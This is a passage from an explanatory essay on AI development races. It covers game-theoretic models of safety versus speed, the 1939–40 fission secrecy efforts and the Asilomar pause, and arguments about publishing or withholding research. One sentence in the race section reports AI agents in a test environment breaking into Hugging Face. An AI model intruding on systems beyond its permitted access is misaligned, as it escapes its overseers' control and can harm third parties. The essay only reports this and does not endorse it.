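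A close race is no longer always dangerous. Two states that are level each have a fair chance of reaching the safe version first, so both can hold back. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is also fairly safe. The trouble comes from a state that is behind, badly wants to stop its rival, and still has a decent chance of winning with what it already has. It gambles, and its rival may then take more risks to finish first. If the trailing state caught up, the risk would fall.

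In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Safe moves earn a steady return, while unsafe moves bring a player closer to a large prize but risk losing everything. If both players always play safe, each can expect 59 points. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival can expect 121.6, before allowing for the risk of losing it all. When this risk is below about 52%, a player facing a safe opponent does better by being unsafe, so mutual safety can't last. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports the same game played by AI language models, whose strategies were more extreme than people's. Neither experiment involved a real danger, and an unsafe player risked only its own winnings.

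The loser of a race can also cause harm while the race is under way. In Armstrong's model only the winner's precautions matter, because nobody else finishes. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser runs risky tests along the way. Both sides then choose less safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI development looks more like this version. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test environment, and the harm they could do did not depend on whether OpenAI was ahead of its competitors.

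### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that once a race is under way, the threat of a disaster, however bad, will not necessarily make everybody hold back. In the paper's model, two sides can each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, but both suffer equally if deployment goes wrong.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of going well. If it goes well, the prize is worth 60, and if it goes badly, each side loses 100.

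- The side that deploys can expect 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 − 10 = −30.
- The side that lets its rival deploy can expect −0.5 × 100 = −50.

If the other side deploys, a side does better by deploying too, even though it expects to lose overall. The expected loss of 50 from catastrophe is the same either way, so the choice depends only on whether half the prize exceeds the cost of deploying, which it does for any prize above 20. The prize would have to exceed 120 for deployment to be worthwhile in itself.

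Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region", because both sides would rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020. A greater danger therefore does not slow the race, but it makes racing a worse mistake. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country can avoid war by not striking first, so it is more reluctant to strike when the war would be more destructive.

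The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one side waits, the rival deploys straight away, with the same chance of disaster. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −30. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the players in that model decide before the race begins, whereas AI developers are already in one.

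But restraint can still help once a race is under way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment in a race with no finish line. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of the safety research. The leading firm can therefore reduce the danger by holding back, at least until the other firm catches up. Because a firm's own speed affects how likely a disaster is, the firm now has a reason to consider that risk when choosing its speed.

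Suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of 2, that its rival's progress shrinks them at a rate of 1, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both keep level with the safety research, profits grow at 0.5. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster that racing brings, which Fudenberg and Koh average over the whole race:

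- below 0.5, racing pays better than pacing, and lasting restraint is impossible;
- between 0.5 and 1, both firms may race or both may pace, depending on what each expects of the other (an assurance game);
- above 1, even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by holding back for a while, so permanent racing can't last.

In one example, where the rate is 0.9, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced. But the leader has to let the follower catch up before the two can settle into a common pace, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep its lead and race forever.

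Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose again and again, so they can use knowledge of their rivals to reward restraint. Armstrong's teams also learn each other's capabilities, but they have no later chance to respond, so the knowledge can only tempt them to abandon restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm hide its newest model for a fixed time before deploying it. The longer the delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices, so in the middle range the firms can keep to a common pace only if the delay is short.

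Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize stays just as large. The events of 2026 only partly support this prediction. The Hugging Face incident led to calls for a slowdown, but OpenAI paused only briefly.

### When the winner does not take everything

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares races in which the final prize is worth far more than anything earned along the way with long races in which companies depend mostly on those earnings. In the model, a company that ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy has done best, so the model shows which behaviour spreads.

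Suppose unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and have a 60% chance of a setback. If only the final prize matters, a company's average gain per unit of time is as follows, where 1 is the whole prize won at the safe speed.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Company is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe companies split a prize worth 1, so each gets 0.5. An unsafe company beats a safe one and gets the prize sooner, which raises the prize's value to 1.5. But it has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected payoff is 0.6. Two unsafe companies split that 0.6, so each expects 0.3. Each company therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both were safe.

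If unsafe companies are v times as fast as safe ones, all companies do better if they are all safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%, and regulation helps between them. Above 78%, companies are careful even without regulation. A safety rule would make them all worse off if the risk were below 33%, because they would gain from moving fast.

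In a long race with the same 60% risk, safe companies take over instead, because each unsafe step brings only modest extra income and a setback would make a company lose everything it has earned. If the risk is low enough, companies may even be more cautious than is good for them, in which case Han and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take risks.

That advice doesn't apply to a catastrophe, because Han's welfare measure averages only the gains of the companies in the race. The main results for short races hold when competitors share the setback, but the calculation excludes people outside the race. A 30% risk that is acceptable to companies staking their own profits could be far too high for everyone else.

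Companies could also reduce the prize for winning by agreeing to share it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies Armstrong's model to this idea. Suppose enmity is 1 and A's lead is 0.1. Without sharing, A can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. If the winner gives away 25%, B gets 0.25 from A's safe success and 0.75 from its own, and A can maintain 0.15. If the winner gives away 40%, A can maintain 0.3. Sharing a small part helps little, and only an equal split removes the danger. Tan's model also requires a nearly equal split. In the example above, the second side would have to receive about 45% of the prize to eliminate the suicide region. Tan's other remedy is to make a developer liable for twice the loss a catastrophe causes one side. That could deter a reckless deployment, though nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe.

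*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize. In its model, three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research while AI progresses from automated programming to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. When they follow the common rule that is best for them as a group, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4%.

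Gan considers two reasons for the gap. Each lab wants to win, and each counts only its own share of the harm its speed might do. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 8.3 percentage points. If winning did not matter, a lab would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.75 points. The contest must account for the difference. Removing the contest before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, but the contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders. When the risk at full speed is 25%, the average falls to 44%.

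Gan takes the starting numbers, 18 months and 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at that speed. A lab might also go fast because its leaders think the danger is small, and then the prize would explain less of its speed. It is more telling that Armstrong, Han and Gan all find that more competitors usually make matters worse, although their models are very different.

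Openness can also remove the reward for getting ahead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow down to the common pace. In Armstrong's model, however, two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all, because they can still win by cutting safety. Gan's ideal case rules this out because every lab immediately gains any advance that one of them makes. Real publication is slower and incomplete, so it could bring rivals closer together without removing the reward for getting ahead.

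### Whether going slower is safer

Armstrong's formula assumes a fixed trade-off between speed and safety. In practice, people may also use a technology sooner because it is safer. In one of Stafford's examples, where enmity is 0.3, both states use their most powerful version of the technology at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster when used is below about 17%. Just above 17%, the state that is behind decides to wait. A safety improvement that lowers the chance from just above 17% to just below it therefore raises the overall risk.

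Stafford and colleagues find that a large enough safety improvement still helps, and that even small improvements help if enmity is so high that both states would use the dangerous version anyway. But a developer that makes its model somewhat safer should ask whether this will lead it or its rivals to release something they would otherwise have withheld.

Slowing down does not automatically reduce danger either. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, from the danger of using existing models. A slower pace gives researchers more time to learn before each new model, but it also exposes people to the current ones for longer. In Gan's calibration, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been, so delay is well worth it. If researchers learned nothing in that year, delay could make things worse.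 This supports Amodei's view that a pause is more useful now than it was in 2023, since there is more to study.

In this model, putting more computing power into safety also can't fully make up for a lack of time. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5% but kept racing, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, still far above the 4% under the common rule.

### Teams that mean well

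The models also apply to teams that aren't greedy, because enmity can have other causes. A team that cares only about humanity may believe that its rival would misuse a powerful AI, and it will then count the rival's success as a serious loss. Enmity is the only condition Stafford and colleagues vary that never makes the race safer when it rises.

Good motives don't help much without trust, either. Suppose that A leads by 0.1 and neither team minds who wins, so enmity is 0. Under Armstrong's formula, A can then be completely safe. But suppose B suspects that A's precautions are only 80% as effective as A says. If A's safety level is s, B will overtake when s − 0.1 > 0.8s, so A can stay ahead only by keeping its safety at 0.5 or below. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

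Tan finds a similar effect. In the example with a prize of 60, suppose that each side thinks it has a 50% chance of deploying safely and that its rival has only a 40% chance. Going first then seems to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a gain of 10 if a catastrophe is a loss of 100. That gain alone covers the cost of deployment, so each side would rather deploy first for any prize above zero. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more reason they have to deploy first. Amodei's argument for staying at the front to raise standards has the same weakness if every company applies it to itself.

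A careful team can also become less careful when its rival is less cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which one side is less concerned about a disaster than the other. The more concerned side responds by lowering its own safety, and takes risks that it would not take against an equally cautious rival.

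## Two earlier attempts to hold back research: nuclear fission and recombinant DNA

Scientists have occasionally tried to hold back dangerous research by agreement, without government orders. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke started from 20 leads and found six cases similar enough to AI development to compare. The two most successful were physicists' effort to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939 and 1940, and biologists' pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and 1975. Katja Grace examined both for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk, to check whether the familiar success stories are true.

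### Szilard's proposal

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Germany. In fission, a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron can split and release energy. If each split frees neutrons that split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. If each split causes two more, a single split leads to more than a million after 20 steps. At the start of 1939, nobody had shown that fission freed neutrons.

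Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) used letters, cables and later interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did next.

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the chain reaction as an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would work and taking precautions.

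On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, to say that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own fission experiments, so the French now knew that they had a competitor. Fermi said nothing about keeping the work secret. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

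Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing them. When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also expected Joliot-Curie to change his mind, since the Americans could read the French results while withholding their own.

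On March 31 another of Szilard's friends, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

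Around April 5 Joliot-Curie refused, replying that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington work concerned a harmless side effect, and asked again. Joliot-Curie cabled, "MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW". Szilard's senior colleague at Columbia, George Pegram, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers went to print as well.

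The cables survive, but the fuller account of the French group's reasons comes from what its members remembered years later. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. The group also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to be proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Apart from Joliot-Curie's objection to secrecy, all these reasons depended on what the French expected other people to do. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the plan more believable.

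### What the French papers set off

On April 22, *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Columbia's estimate of two had made one look barely possible.

Governments soon became interested. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission on April 29, and a secret War Office project began immediately afterwards. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government.

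The letters and the meeting are documented, but the claim that the French article caused them is an inference. Weart is confident of it for Britain and Germany, and thinks it possible for the Soviet Union. He says the result was official research into nuclear energy, whereas MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's study of Szilard concludes that the publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

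It is harder to say how much time French silence would have gained. Ord notes that once they knew of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week. No one could have hidden the general danger either, since according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986) it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. The physicists could still have hidden the neutron count, which few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to measure. Silence from Paris might therefore have delayed the German programme, but it probably would not have prevented it.

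### The secrecy of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its physicists kept publishing. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the American government to set up a uranium committee, which Szilard hoped would impose secrecy. At one of the committee's rare meetings, in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

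In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also recognised that not publishing would hurt a young physicist more than a famous one, and proposed a fund to pay those who gave up publications.

The most important result withheld that spring concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium. The moderator must also absorb few neutrons. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939 and also asked Fermi to keep it secret.

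Later that year German physicists measured the same quantity and got it wrong. They concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. Germany captured the main source, a plant in Norway, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it, and the Germans never obtained enough heavy water.

Documents confirm the American secrecy and the German mistake, but they don't show what German physicists would have done with the American figure. Weart says only that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord reports that Soviet physicists also measured graphite correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but it apparently went unnoticed in the countries that needed it. An American paper might have gone unnoticed too, though one by Fermi would probably have attracted more attention.

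Most German reactor experiments also used an inefficient arrangement of uranium and moderator. Grace judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. But they may have made little difference in the end, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Another secret gave the Americans less of an advantage over Germany. In May 1940 Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded him to withhold his paper. According to Ord, German scientists had the same idea that July. The Soviet Union learned of plutonium's value for a bomb from its spies in 1943.

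In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without realising its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already asking journal editors to send papers on fission to his committee at the National Research Council, which would show sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected the papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and credit for the authors' public spirit.

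The editors agreed as France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement and more than a year before the United States entered the war. Szilard had proposed much of this in 1939. But now scientists in France and Britain were keeping quiet too, and American physicists no longer had to trust every other laboratory to withhold results, because the journals refused papers that the committee had not cleared.

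### Flerov and the missing papers

Anyone who read the journals could notice that scientists were publishing less. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that all three countries were working on a bomb. Physicists and officials ignored his letters, so in 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the Soviet work. The museum adds that it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

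Flerov's letter probably did not start the Soviet bomb programme, because Soviet intelligence had learned of British plans for a bomb before he wrote it. A report on those plans arrived from London in September 1941, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, summarised his agents' findings in a letter addressed to Stalin and dated March 10, 1942. Flerov wrote to Stalin in mid-1942, and on September 28 the Soviet leadership ordered uranium research to resume. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, concludes that Flerov's letter was not decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, also credit the intelligence reports. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, think the leaders also listened to several scientists, whose claims the intelligence supported.

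The silence may have mattered more because of Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence and also noticed that the uranium papers had stopped. He asked Soviet agents in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find the laboratories doing the work. Shamberg does not date this request, so it is unclear whether it led to the London report. Accounts also differ on when the silence became noticeable. Ord writes that the Soviets drew their conclusion in 1940, Kovalchuk and colleagues say the papers disappeared at the end of that year, and Shamberg writes that nothing new appeared after the autumn of 1941. The secrecy certainly helped two attentive readers work out what was happening, but nobody has shown that it sped up the Soviet bomb.

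### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz's discovery about EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA, suddenly made this much easier. Until then, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*, technical difficulty had made the hazards seem distant. Biologists now worried that a bacterium carrying dangerous new genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

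In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting to review the risks. They could not enforce the pause, but researchers complied.

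About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four participants who were not scientists recalls having the job of telling the others how harshly society would punish them if a microbe escaped and did harm. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg observed that scientists saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own.

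The participants replaced the general pause with graded rules. They estimated the risk of each type of experiment and set precautions to match. This allowed most work to resume, though some experiments stayed under a moratorium. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, later made the recommendations a condition of its grants.

According to Loke, the effort succeeded partly because the field was small, journals helped, and eminent biologists such as Berg, David Baltimore and Sydney Brenner supported it. Scientists also had a selfish motive, because they feared that if they did nothing, outsiders would regulate their work. James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had signed the 1974 letter but voted against the Asilomar recommendations. The rules then became a condition of funding, so compliance no longer depended on goodwill.

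It is less clear that the pause prevented any harm. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Grace's study of Asilomar finds that the dangers that prompted the conference turned out to be effectively nonexistent, and that experts disagree about whether scientists should have realised this at the time. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general. It also plausibly averted regulation, though Grace does not judge whether avoiding regulation was good for society.

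### Why the physicists' plan failed in 1939 and the biologists' pause held

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups able to do the work | Two were measuring neutrons from fission, though the French believed there were many more | A small international field |
| State rivalry | War was approaching, and the plan excluded the dictatorships | No comparable race between states |
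| Cost of waiting | Credit for discoveries, and funding for nuclear power | A delay of several months that others shared |
| Condition for resuming | Certainty that publication would do no harm | An international review, then precautions matched to each risk |

Even though Columbia and Paris were the only two groups running this kind of experiment in early 1939, they failed to agree to withhold their results. The Paris group thought laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, so they expected someone else to publish if they did not.

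Rivalry between states gave the physicists a reason for secrecy but also made secrecy hard to maintain. They could not ask German scientists to stop, so they could only try to keep results from them, and any one group could undo this by publishing (an example of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse). The biologists, by contrast, were worried about accidents in their own laboratories, so each laboratory that paused reduced the danger, whatever the others did.

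Under the plan that Weisskopf cabled to Paris, journals would record who had made a discovery first, so physicists would lose less by waiting to publish. The plan didn't help a group that needed published results to raise money. The biologists had less to lose by waiting, because only about seven months passed between Berg's letter and the Asilomar meeting, and their competitors were waiting too.

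The physicists also had no practical way of deciding when to resume. Weisskopf did not say in his cable who would judge that the danger had passed, and with war approaching, the wait could have lasted years. The biologists could expect a meeting to review their pause, and after it most could resume work if they took specified precautions. But a clear condition for resuming can be too narrow. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* argues that the thinking after Asilomar equated safety with physical containment, which does not suit organisms intended for release, such as genetically modified crops.

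### What applies to AI companies

People concerned with AI still look to these cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Federation and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Washington in February 2026 on the nuclear age's lessons for AI. The research group AI Impacts counts Szilard's secret patent among the closer historical parallels to early action on AI risk, partly because the threat was new and people could expect it to arrive abruptly.

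Loke thinks that AI research may be too large a field for voluntary restraint, but that restraint is more likely to work among the few groups trying to build AGI. Commercial competition makes restraint harder. Loke quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that even biologists would now find a voluntary consensus far harder to reach, because their field has grown and commercial pressure has intensified competition.

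Both efforts gained support when the danger became vivid, so Loke suggests identifying in advance the events that should serve as alarms for AI. Berg's group also drew attention to the danger by going public. Quartz compares this to the decision of Geoffrey Hinton, a leading computer scientist, to leave Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI.

The history also counts against relying on companies alone. Loke finds that governments usually made the scientists' rules official later, as the US government did for nuclear research with a secrecy law in 1946.

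Ord warns against using the atomic bomb to predict what will happen with AI. Writing in 2022, he pointed out that the world was not on the brink of total war, that AI is not itself a weapon, and that companies might do more of the work than national programmes. He hoped these differences would prevent an arms race. That looks less likely since President Trump rejected a slowdown, but AI companies still have customers and investors to consider, unlike the wartime physicists.

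Ord is more confident that spying will work again. Soviet agents got key ideas out of the American and British programmes about two months to two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. Their success may have been exceptional, since the Soviet Union could recruit from communist networks abroad and no other country spied as successfully. If AI secrets leak at a similar rate, a company that builds a powerful system first can't count on having time to make it safe before its rivals catch up. Ord therefore concludes that work on safety and control has to proceed alongside work on capabilities.

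## Whether to publish or withhold research results

By early April 1939, physicists had published that fission releases neutrons, but not how many, and Szilard thought the number was still worth hiding. A developer can divide an AI result in the same way, into four parts: the fact that a capability exists; the method, meaning the ideas, data and code behind it; the weights, which are the finished model; and the safety findings, meaning the dangers researchers have found and their ways of testing for and controlling them.

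Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that different parts of a research result help different people. A new idea is most useful to strong teams that could not quite have come up with it themselves. Code does more for weaker teams, because a strong team can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model. Knowing only that something works gives rivals a reason to try it, but it also gives governments and possible victims a reason to prepare.

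### Openness and the chance to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers these kinds of openness separately. He thinks nearly all of them do good in the short run, because they let more people use existing techniques at little cost. He is less sure about the period just before very advanced AI. Developers will then have to solve alignment, which he calls the control problem, and society will have to make sure that whoever has the AI uses it for the common good, which he calls the political problem.

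If publication gives every developer the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so leads shrink. Suppose that the last part of a control system takes six months to build and test, and that nobody can start on it until the rest of the AI works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead would lose first place by doing it, perhaps to a less careful team. The same applies to precautions that make an AI slower or weaker. Publication also adds competitors, which makes it more likely that one will go ahead without safeguards.

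But openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. Krakovna (2016) notes in *Clopen AI* that people who work on AI safety also disagree about openness, and that many fear concentrating the power to create AGI. Bostrom adds that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability, because a team soon finds out if its AI doesn't work but can fool itself about safety for much longer.

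He doubts that many AIs in different hands would keep each other in check, because developers who all build on the same open code may build systems with the same flaw.

Bostrom favours sharing safety techniques, as long as they don't reveal too much else, and sharing goals and plans, which builds trust between rivals. He thinks openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He expects openness about science and code to do little harm early on, since the knowledge would have spread anyway before the critical stage. Near that stage, it could take away the leader's chance to pause.

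A developer could therefore publish its research at first and withhold results later. But others couldn't treat its early openness as a promise to share power, because it could stop sharing when sharing matters most.

Part of the disagreement is about values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to want advanced AI sooner if it would greatly extend lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks openness about methods looks worse on that view. He calls all these conclusions tentative. The Institute for Progress's estimate of how much distillation has shortened the American lead over China supports his claim that shared knowledge narrows leads.

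### When publication helps defenders

Bostrom writes mostly about the race between developers. Shevlane and Dafoe look at deliberate misuse and ask whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders.

An attacker gains from a publication only if they could not have found the knowledge themselves and can use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, a good defence exists, and they can put it in place everywhere at a reasonable cost.

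Software flaws meet these conditions well. A programmer can often fix one within weeks, and automatic updates carry the fix to most users. Locks meet them less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building. Nuclear engineering meets them even less well, since plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

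AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security, but Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like physical locks, whose flaws are harder to fix than those in software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will often increase misuse overall.

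Whether to publish or withhold results depends on the capability. Claude Mythos finds flaws in software, which defenders can act on. A developer with such a model can report the flaws privately to the software's makers, but this protects people only as fast as programmers write the fixes and users install them.

Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that someone else will publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this argument out of the decision, because if everyone accepts it, everyone publishes. They suggest that a researcher ask what the whole field should do in such cases. This approach may be too strict when another group is certain to publish within days, since withholding then achieves almost nothing. But researchers can easily be wrong about whether others will publish, as the French physicists were in 1939 about the neutron count.

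### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every group means well and thinks carefully, a result can come out when it shouldn't. Suppose that 20 groups each hold the same dangerous result, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 64%. For N groups that each have a probability p of making the mistake, it is

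1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each group independently has a 5% chance of deciding to publish a dangerous result, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five groups and 92% with 50. The most optimistic group decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this effect after the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

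The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 5%.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and all kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

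The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something good. If a pause needs every developer to take part, a single developer that wrongly thinks the pause would be harmful can prevent it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. The first is for the groups to pool their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. But the evidence may itself be the dangerous information, and people can still disagree after hearing all of it.

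A group that can't consult the others can require a higher estimated benefit before it publishes. If it is the only one that wants to publish, its estimate is probably the highest and therefore probably too high. In one version of a model of this problem, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the apparent benefit is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if the benefit looks larger than 0.54 times the typical error in an estimate, and with four, only if it looks larger than the typical error.

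Alternatively, the groups can keep their own opinions but agree to follow a shared decision about whether to publish. They might follow an existing law or institution, hold a vote, or, if they can't communicate, each imagine how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help, because only that person's mistake could then cause publication. In the example with 20 groups, this would cut the risk from 64% to 5%. Under majority voting, at least 11 groups would have to make the mistake, which has a chance of less than one in a billion if their mistakes are independent.

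Deferring to the group can also silence someone who is right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do harm, so if Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their principle.

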